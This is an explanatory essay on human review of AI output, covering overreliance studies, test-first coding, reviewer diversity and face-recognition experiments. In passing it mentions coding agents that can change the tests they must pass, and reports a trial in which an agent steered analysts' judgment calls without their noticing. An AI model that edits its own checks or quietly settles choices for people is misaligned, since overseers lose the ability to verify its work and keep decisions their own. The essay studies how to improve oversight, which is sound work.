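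*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people work with an AI that is about as accurate as they are. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which means a reviewer who sees them would catch fewer of the AI's errors but also reject fewer of its correct answers.

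Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

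These findings are compatible because an explanation makes the answer easier to check in some tasks than in others. A reader can follow a line drawn through a maze in seconds and easily see if it crosses a wall. To judge an argument for answer C on a law school test, the reader still has to work through the question, so the explanation saves little effort and mostly makes the answer sound more convincing. On this account, highlighting key words in a book review also helps little, because reading the whole review takes hardly any effort.

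Reviewers can miss errors even when checking takes little effort. Most people in the food-choice experiment overlooked an ingredient that the AI had left off its list, perhaps because nothing in the list drew attention to the gap. An explanation is easiest to check when the error is in something it contains, such as a wrong number or a quotation that isn't in the source. If the AI has missed something, the reviewer needs to search the original material, and an explanation can make them less likely to do so.

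Citations can mislead too. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up right answers after judging that a source supported the language model's wrong one. A real source that seems to support a wrong answer may be more dangerous than no source, because the reviewer has checked something and feels entitled to stop.

Designers can also show only part of an explanation and leave reviewers to work out the rest, hoping they will think about the problem instead of just reading the conclusion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), however, partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict. Omitting part of an explanation makes the AI's answer harder to check, and people may respond by checking less. Partial explanations might still do better where a full explanation is persuasive but hard to verify,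 since there is less to gain from reading all of it.

A better division might be between evidence and argument. A pointer to the relevant line of a document, or to a region of a scan, lets the reviewer check that spot without accepting a conclusion. An argument that the line breaches the contract, or that the region is a tumor, replaces the reviewer's own reasoning. In the experiment on mental health crises, the flags that left clinicians' decisions unbiased were pointers of this kind. However, a reviewer who goes straight to the marked region may not look elsewhere.

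The software can show the AI's rationale after the reviewer has recorded an answer, at least when the reviewer and the AI disagree. The reviewer can then look for the step where their reasoning diverges. Showing the rationale on demand, as in the food-choice experiment, is a weaker arrangement because people can request it before they have thought about the case.

### The same mark from a teacher or an AI

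People can review the same answer differently depending on what they are told about its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

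The mark was always 5, which was three points off the fair mark. It was too harsh for half the teachers, who saw an exercise with four of its five answers correct that deserved 8. It was too lenient for the others, who saw an exercise with one correct answer that deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

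| | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this distance was 22% greater, after adjusting for differences between the teachers and between regions. The simple averages in the table differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of the same size. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

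The researchers attribute the label's effect on harsh marks to a harsh AI seeming competent. They asked the teachers afterwards to rate the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and calculated that perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. The explanation fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human colleague's even when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may partly have been justifying that choice.

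The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among their counterparts. If these differences are real, a school shouldn't assume that its keenest users of AI will be its best reviewers. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the differences could be due to chance.

Under either label, teachers' marks were off by an average of between 1.4 and 1.9 points, even though they had the information to get the mark exactly right. These errors mattered more than the label did. Some of the error may come from anchoring on the 5. Some may reflect how teachers grade, since several wrote that they would consider a student's illness or family circumstances, and many would hesitate to give anyone 2 out of 10. A group that graded the exercise without seeing a mark would have separated the two explanations.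 If anchoring explains much of the error, hiding the mark would help far more than hiding who gave it.

Other experts have trusted AI less than a conventional test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors made a diagnosis and a treatment decision. Some then received an AI's prediction and others the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, before deciding again. The prediction and the dipstick were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

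The doctors who did use the AI misread it in other ways. They treated its positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't. When they saw the AI's prediction along with a second signal that added nothing new, they counted both. As a result, doctors prescribed more antibiotics with the AI's prediction than with the dipstick, even though they were more skeptical of the AI.

In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, the label "AI" made no significant difference to physicians' accuracy. Across the three experiments with professionals, then, the label increased deference to some errors in one, reduced the use of good evidence in another and had no measurable effect in the third. The experiments also compared AI with different alternatives. Unlike a colleague, a dipstick is a familiar test with a known record. In clinical trials, the direction of an assessor's bias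 depended on what the assessor expected of the treatment, and people's expectations of AI vary at least as much. Those expectations are also changing quickly, so any of these results is a poor guide to how the next group of reviewers will respond.

That unpredictability is a reason to hide the label when possible. Organizations usually can't hide it, because reviewers know that their job is to check an AI. To hide it, an organization would have to mix human and AI work in one queue, as a school might with marks from teachers and software. It could then also measure the label's effect by revealing the source of a random half of the items.

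Outside experiments, hiding the source deprives reviewers of useful information. In the Greek and Danish experiments, the information was equally good whatever its label, so the label didn't help people judge it. In practice, a language model and a colleague make different mistakes. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a legal brief will check whether the cited cases exist, but might not if they thought a colleague had written it. Goulas's team has registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad without adding to their workload.

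### What to withhold, and until when

Information that has no bearing on the judgment, such as a suspect's criminal record, should stay hidden throughout. The rest is useful at some point, so the main decision is when to show it.

| Information | When to show it | What the reviewer loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Order of candidates | After comparing every candidate | Time, and perhaps some matches that would have been at the top |
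| Confidence score | After the reviewer records an answer and their own confidence | A way to concentrate on doubtful answers |
| Pointers to evidence | From the start if they are quick to check and the reviewer will also search elsewhere | Speed |
| Argument for the answer | After the first answer, at least where it differs from the AI's | Ideas the reviewer might not have had |
| Source of the answer | After the first answer | Knowledge of that source's typical mistakes |

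The evidence for these timings is uneven. There is good evidence that the order of a list affects experts, but none of these studies tested whether shuffling the list reduces their errors. A 2026 oversight study that hid both confidence and order even found fewer corrections. An organization should try each change on part of its work, with planted errors, before adopting it everywhere.

Designers who hide part of the AI's output have to check that the parts still shown don't give it away. A rationale nearly always reveals the answer it supports, and so does a list that puts the AI's preferred answer first. A pointer to a passage can also reveal the AI's verdict if the software shows one only when the AI has found a problem. To keep the pointer and still hide the verdict, the software would have to mark the relevant passage in every document, including those where the AI found nothing wrong.

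## Writing specifications and tests before seeing AI-generated code

Before asking an AI for a program, a person can write down what the program must do. This commits them to a judgment before the AI's answer exists, so nothing has to be hidden from them. Programmers call this description a specification, and it may be a long document or a single sentence. A test is code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires. In test-driven development, which is much older than AI coding tools, programmers write a test first, watch it fail because the program doesn't exist yet, and then write code until it passes.

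A test that the reviewer writes before seeing the AI's code works like a recorded first answer. The computer checks the code against the test and can repeat the check whenever the code changes, even if the reviewer has since come to like the AI's version.

### A bill that loses a cent

Suppose a restaurant app has to split a bill of 100 cents among three people. The AI writes code that divides 100 by 3, drops the remainder and charges each person 33 cents. The three shares add up to 99, so the restaurant loses a cent.

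A reviewer who began by writing "the shares must add up to the total" can turn that sentence into a test. If the code produces shares that add up to 99 instead of 100, the test fails, so the reviewer can detect the error without finding the faulty line or even being able to read it.

Suppose AI-generated code splits 100 cents three ways and returns 33, 33 and 33, losing a cent. A reviewer who reads the code before writing a test sees a division that looks sensible. They may then run the code and write a test that expects those numbers. This is worse than having no test, because it records the error as correct behavior. A colleague who later fixes the missing cent will see the test fail and may undo the fix.

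An AI model that writes tests for its own code can make the same mistake. If it took "split equally" to mean that everyone pays the same whole number of cents, its test will expect 33 too. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) studies models that write the code before the tests and concludes that the order matters, because such tests may confirm the model's interpretation of the task instead of checking the code against the specification. The code can then pass every test and still be wrong, even with high coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the code.

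In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a survey of 131 software professionals, several respondents said they used language models to generate tests. One described the model's tests as a guide and a starting point. Using them this way is fairly safe if the programmer then works out the expected results independently. Having one model write the code and another write the tests may also help, although even independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

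### TiCoder: questions before code

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft Research and the University of Pennsylvania, was an early attempt to put tests before code in work with a language model. The first paper on it, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used only simulated users. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, then tried it on people. It works like this:

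1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, but the user doesn't see the programs yet.
3. The software runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user one test and asks whether the expected result is right.
5. The user answers yes or no, or says that the input makes no sense. In a second version, the user supplies the expected result.
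6. The software discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and may ask about another test.
7. The user sees the approved tests and the remaining programs.

For example, a user might ask for a function that recognizes lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder could ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A user who had only two words in mind will say no, which clears up an ambiguity in the request before they read any code.

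The software prefers questions that divide the candidates evenly, because either answer will then eliminate many of them. It scores each test by

score = size of smaller group / size of larger group

where one group of candidates passes the test and the other fails it. With ten candidates, a five–five split scores 1, a nine–one split scores 0.11, and a test on which all ten agree scores 0.

This saves the user's time, but it is a weak safeguard against mistakes that the model makes every time. If all ten candidates charge each diner 33 cents, a test of whether the shares add up to 100 will fail on all ten and score 0. TiCoder will rank that test below any on which the candidates differ, so it is least likely to show it to the user. A person who writes tests before seeing the model's tests isn't limited to the points on which its programs differ.

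### What TiCoder did for 15 programmers

In the user study, 15 programmers each completed three short tasks, with a different assistant for each. One assistant showed five AI-written programs, one of them correct. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, usually leaving three or four. The participants had to find the correct program or say that none was correct.

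| | Programs only | User judges the tests | User supplies the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Judging tests first significantly improved correctness. Supplying the results also raised average correctness compared with programs alone, but not significantly. Both versions significantly reduced the reported workload, and the differences in time could be due to chance. So in this experiment, thinking about tests first didn't add the unpopular work one might expect from a forcing function.

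Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer programs to read. The researchers also picked tests that would each eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, whereas the tests in a real project may eliminate none. The tasks were functions of a few lines, written by GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated.

The experiment also didn't have users write their own tests before seeing the AI's work. The model chose the inputs in both versions, and in the more successful one it also proposed the results. Users made more mistakes in the version where they supplied the results themselves, which is closer to independent-first judgment. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the answer wrongly said 3.

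Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed if the model had proposed 3 as the result. That worry is reasonable, although in another task everyone who judged the model's two wrong results said they were wrong. The study is too small to show how often people approve a model's bad tests.

A wrong answer in TiCoder makes the software discard every correct program. A person who answers 3 has either misread the request or wants something different from what it says, and it's useful to find out which. Software could treat the disagreement as a case for adjudication by recording the person's answer, revealing the model's and asking the person to settle the difference before it discards anything.

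Simulations in which the user always answered correctly suggest that the benefit of a test also depends on how the software uses it. On one set of beginners' problems, GPT-4's first program was right 67% of the time. Including one correct test in the request raised this to 78%, and including all the available tests raised it to 81%. Asking the user one well-chosen question and discarding the programs that conflicted with the answer raised it to 82%. A program may still fail a test that was included in the request, so someone has to run the tests as well.

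It can help to hide a few tests from the model. If the model has access to the test with 100 cents and three people, it could write code that works only for that bill. Coding agents, which plan a task, edit files and run programs by themselves, can often change the tests too, so the reviewer should keep a copy that the agent can't edit.

Research on people who settle the tests before AI writes the code is still at an early stage. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) is a plan for such a study, published before the results. Participants will use a code editor add-on to move from a specification to tests and then to the finished function, with a model's help. The add-on will log each action, which should show how people change the tests and how long that takes.

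### Why extra checks missed the defects

The best recent evidence on why people miss errors in AI-written code comes from an experiment in which participants reviewed the code after it was generated. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks participants had to run. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was correct. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

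In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, and traced how far each participant got.

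| What the participant did | Attempts | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | 39% |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without following the earlier steps. The correction rate was therefore 39%, although participants had made some extra check in nearly every case. Many of these checks were too general to help. In 23 attempts, participants only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its work or did something similar. In five others, they had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

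Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. They reported a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 failed attempts that they rated. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

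Between the first three tasks and the last three, participants learned how their programs had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but their checks exposed and identified the defect more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it needs replication.

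### Choices the specification leaves open

Requiring the shares of a bill to add up to 100 cents doesn't settle who pays the extra cent when the bill doesn't divide evenly. If an agent always charges it to the first person on the list, no test will fail. The code isn't wrong, but the agent has made a choice the customer may never hear about. In data analysis, such choices can determine the conclusion.

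In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomized trial of how experts make such choices when working with an agent. As Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains, people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to estimate whether an advisory program had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code, a coding agent, for about an hour and then recommended either extending the program to all farms or ending it.

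Four choices came up along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating costs.
- **Comparison:** productivity levels after adjusting for differences between farms, or changes in productivity over time.
- **Farms covered:** the whole membership, or only the farms enrolled in the program.
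- **Weighting:** every farm counts equally, or farms that produce more count for more.

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent then made an honest case for that option to the analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. Assuming nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of these decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

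The choice of how to weight farms can greatly change the result. Suppose nine small farms each produce 100 tonnes and one large farm produces 9,100. The program raises output by 10% on the small farms and does nothing for the large one. The average gain is 9% if every farm counts equally, but 0.9% if farms are weighted by output. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Both calculations are correct, but the first would favor keeping the program and the second would favor ending it.

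The trial shows the same indirect influence. The agent's preference about the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The agent had so much influence partly because it often spoke first. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent supplied the first answer they considered, along with reasons for it. With a doctor who has already made a diagnosis, it might instead change an existing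 answer.

A manager would have learned little about the agent's influence from the analysts' own accounts. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen points out that a reviewer looking for mistakes in the finished analysis wouldn't notice the influence either, because both options were defensible.

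The researchers had told the agent to take sides, so the 86% isn't an estimate of what happens in everyday use. The trial also used a single task with made-up data, and the analysts were new to the subject of farming. But even when the researchers didn't tell the agent to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that used it might therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent confirmation.

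IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. If the two sets of analyses are comparable, the agent prevented many real errors, but it also settled questions that had no single right answer. Analysts would do better to keep the agent and settle those questions themselves before it starts.

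### Would committing first have helped?

Neither study had people write specifications or tests before seeing AI-generated code. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any intervention. The Anthropic researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option, but their trial varied only which side the agent took.

Writing tests first would probably help with silent defects. Participants in the coding experiment could reopen the written specification at any time, but most lacked a test that applied it to the risky case. Someone who went through the requirements beforehand and wrote an example for each would probably have included a refund. Writing down the expected result should also help people who see the evidence but don't recognize it. If a test requires a total of zero and the program returns 50, the test fails even if nobody notices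 that 50 is wrong.

An experiment could check this by having half the participants write one example and its expected result for each requirement before the agent starts, while the other half spend the same time rereading the requirements. Without this comparison, any benefit might come simply from paying more attention to the task, as Hullman suggested about forcing functions in general.

The case for writing specifications and tests first is weaker for choices with no right answer, because no test can fail. Analysts who had already taken a position switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment also gave up many of their first answers. Writing a choice down might make people stick to it more, or they might switch just as often. At least the record would show which choices changed after the agent gave its view, and a colleague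 could ask why.

Physicists who freeze an analysis before they reveal the result go further, because the plan then determines what they do. An analyst could do the same by settling the outcome, comparison, farms and weighting with the cooperative's board, then telling the agent to carry out that plan. The agent might know of a better method, so the analyst could ask it for objections afterwards and run the analysis both ways. Turner recommends giving agents standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This is easier than writing a plan, but it lets the agent decide what counts as a choice.

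### What the tests leave out

Tests cover only what their author thought of. Suppose code must split a 100-cent bill among three diners. Code that charges the first diner 100 cents and the other two nothing passes a test that the shares add up to the total. A second test, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, would catch this error. Neither test defines what the code should do when the number of diners is zero.

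Some defects are much harder to anticipate than others. In the coding experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the task with refunds, but in only 8% of attempts at the hardest task. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for those who rated themselves advanced. Beginners may need tests the most, but they would probably also write weaker ones.

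*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests of small pieces of code scale poorly in real projects and may not suit the user's expertise. It proposes that agents show people something they can judge, such as a picture of a web page or a summary of how a program handled missing data. Such summaries are easier to review than code, but the reviewer sees them only after the agent has made its decisions. A user who can't write code could still write down beforehand what should happen to missing data, then compare that with the summary.

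People also discover what they want by looking at a draft. A restaurant owner may realize only after trying the app that customers want to pay for their own dishes instead of splitting the bill equally. Fakhoury's team cites earlier research showing that people struggle to write enough tests in advance, and saw something similar in its own study, where one participant working without tests couldn't understand the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they made up an example with a few numbers.

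A specification therefore must be able to change after the first draft, but the reviewer may change it to fit whatever the agent produced. One way to limit this risk is to treat the first draft as a sketch, revise the specification, and write the new tests before the agent tries again. Programmers can also use their existing version control to record why they changed each test. A good reason would be something like "customers want to pay by dish" rather than "the code returns 33".

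*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that people should stop reviewing AI-written code and leave that to other agents. It claims that human reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes the tests, since real scrutiny takes too much effort, and that they can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. The coding experiment gives some support to the first point, because participants missed most of the silent defects and were usually confident when they did, but they were looking at finished code. An agent can check code against a specification, but it can't tell from the code alone that the restaurant wanted something else. Someone still has to say what the program is for, and that takes about the same effort whether the agent writes 100 lines or 10,000.

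Writing specifications and tests first takes time, and people who do it may look less productive. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work. They finished less of the test as a result, so an employer who counted only completed questions would have rated them lower.

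## Assigning reviewers with different expertise

A programmer who doesn't know that customers can get refunds won't write a test for refunds, whether or not they have seen the AI's code. Having reviewers form a judgment before they see the AI's work can help them use what they already know, but it doesn't give them new knowledge, so an organization can choose a reviewer with different expertise.

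Suppose an AI translates a German medicine leaflet into English. Germans write decimals with a comma, so "1,500 mg" means one and a half milligrams. The AI copies the figure unchanged, and English readers will read it as fifteen hundred. A second translator who is concentrating on the wording could easily miss this. A pharmacist who knows that the drug comes in doses of one or two milligrams will probably notice at once, even without knowing German. Different knowledge can therefore lower error correlation even when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, because that answer can conflict with something the reviewer already knows. But if the AI had turned "before meals" into "after meals", both versions would sound plausible to the pharmacist, and only someone who read the German would catch the error.

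### How much another judge adds

The benefit of different errors is easiest to calculate when judges estimate a number and someone averages their estimates. Call the variance of each judge's errors σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors ρ. The sum of n judges' errors has a variance of nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

| Judges | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
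|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.75σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 3 | 0.67σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 10 | 0.55σ² | 0.19σ² |

Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the formula. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand judges can't bring the variance below 0.5σ², so three judges with a correlation of 0.1 will give a lower variance. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that every judge makes in the same direction on every item.

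The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate, but a less accurate second judge can still help. If the second judge's typical error is one and a half times the first's and unrelated to it, a simple average of their judgments has a variance of 0.81σ². That is slightly lower than the 0.85σ² from adding an equally accurate judge whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.7. If the second judge's typical error is twice the first's, the variance of the average rises to 1.25σ², which is worse than the first judge's σ² alone.

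### Face examiners and algorithms

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared adding a second person with adding an algorithm. They gave 57 forensic face examiners, who compare photos for police and courts, three months to judge 20 difficult pairs of photos. The examiners rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Other groups, including students and super-recognizers (people with an unusual natural talent for faces), and four algorithms took the same test. The algorithms were developed between 2015 and 2017 and are long outdated.

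The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair above a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93. To combine an examiner with an algorithm, the researchers converted the algorithm's score to the examiners' scale and averaged the two scores.

| Algorithm | Accuracy alone | Human group with similar accuracy | Averaged with one examiner |
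|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | Students | No better than one examiner |
| 2016 | 0.76 | Fingerprint examiners | About as good as two examiners |
| 2017, first | 0.85 | Super-recognizers | About as good as two examiners |
| 2017, second | 0.96 | Face examiners | Better than two examiners |

With the best algorithm, the median score was a perfect 1.0. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach that score. Ten students together scored 0.88, less than one typical examiner, so combining their judgments did not make up for their lack of skill.

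Phillips and colleagues conclude that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses. The result for the best algorithm is weak evidence of this, because that algorithm was more accurate than the typical examiner. The result for the 2016 algorithm is stronger evidence. That algorithm was much less accurate than an examiner, yet adding it seems to have helped about as much as adding a second examiner, which is hard to explain unless its errors differed from the examiners' errors. The 2015 algorithm was apparently too inaccurate for any difference in its errors to help.

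The choice of photos may have exaggerated the benefit. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a pool that algorithms from 2006 had got entirely wrong, and if newer algorithms share some of the same weaknesses, people would look especially useful on this test. The researchers also chose pairs that people found hard, which could have the opposite effect, so the size of the benefit in ordinary police work is uncertain.

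The examiners also never saw the algorithms' scores, and this may have mattered as much as their expertise. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people compared faces while seeing the predictions of a roughly 93% accurate algorithm. They generally did better with the predictions than without them, but they often failed to reject wrong ones, and as a group they did no better than the algorithm alone. The task and participants were too different from those in Phillips and colleagues' experiment for a direct comparison. Still, a police force that already employs examiners has good reason to collect their ratings before showing them the algorithm's.

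### When the best reviewers agree with the AI

A newer study raises a possible problem with choosing the most skilled reviewers. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared how people and six face recognition systems judged the similarity of faces. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and the systems agreed most with those who scored highest (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). Better recognizers matched the AI's judgments at least 15% more often, depending on the system (Lucy Family Institute, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*).

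An organization that hires the best face recognizers may therefore be hiring the people whose answers most resemble the algorithm's. That would be a problem if they also made the same mistakes, but higher agreement doesn't show that they do. Skilled reviewers would agree more with an accurate algorithm even if their errors were unrelated to its errors, because both are usually right. For example, if an algorithm is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to the reviewers', it will agree with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time on 90.5% of pairs, and with one who is right 75% of the time on 72.5%.

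What matters for review is how often each reviewer corrects the algorithm's errors.

| Share of the algorithm's errors corrected | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who is right 95% of the time | 95% | 76% |
| Reviewer who is right 75% of the time | 75% | 37% |

If both reviewers have the same φ, the skilled one is a much better choice. The weaker reviewer would correct more errors only if their mistakes were only weakly related to the algorithm's and the skilled reviewer's φ was above about 0.2. But the weaker reviewer's mistakes are probably related to the algorithm's, because a blurred photo is hard for everyone.

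Phillips and colleagues' results also suggest that skilled people don't make all the same errors as the algorithm. Averaging the best algorithm's judgments with an examiner's worked better than using either alone, and the researchers found similar results for super-recognizers.

A police force can test candidates on face pairs that its own algorithm gets wrong, mixed with pairs it gets right, and compare their correction rates. The standard test used by Dobolyi and colleagues measures only general skill. The force should repeat its own test when it changes software, because the six systems differed in how closely they agreed with people. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

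### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tried to get different people to make different errors long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, and this answer is very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every version on the same million inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's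 *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided only about 127 times.

One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. In another mistake, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on a poor understanding of geometry and of numerical analysis, the study of how computers calculate.

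Neither studying at different universities nor having more experience prevented programmers from introducing the same faults. The program written by the person with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with other programs. Years of programming evidently hadn't taught this person the mathematics needed to avoid them. A mathematician with little programming skill might have been a more useful reviewer, though nobody tested this.

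### The dispute over Knight and Leveson's result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a later UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

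In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults had often made programs fail on the same inputs. They also argued that the UCLA programmers had less freedom to write different programs, because their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left those choices open. A NASA-led study of 20 programs had meanwhile reached the same conclusion, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

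This is one side's account, but Knight and Leveson seem to be right about independence. That leaves open whether a better process would have reduced the shared failures, which they say no controlled experiment had tested. They claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations assuming independence suggest, not that it was useless.

Mark Joseph, a critic and former student of Avizienis, argued that when most of the programs are wrong, the result is dangerous only if their wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. That is true of a missile interceptor, but Joseph's objection is stronger for human review, because a reviewer can usually wait. If the AI mistranslates a dose as 1,500 mg and the reviewer mistranslates it as 15 mg, the disagreement still sends the leaflet to adjudication. Errors on the same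 item therefore do less harm when there are many possible wrong answers than when the answer is yes or no.

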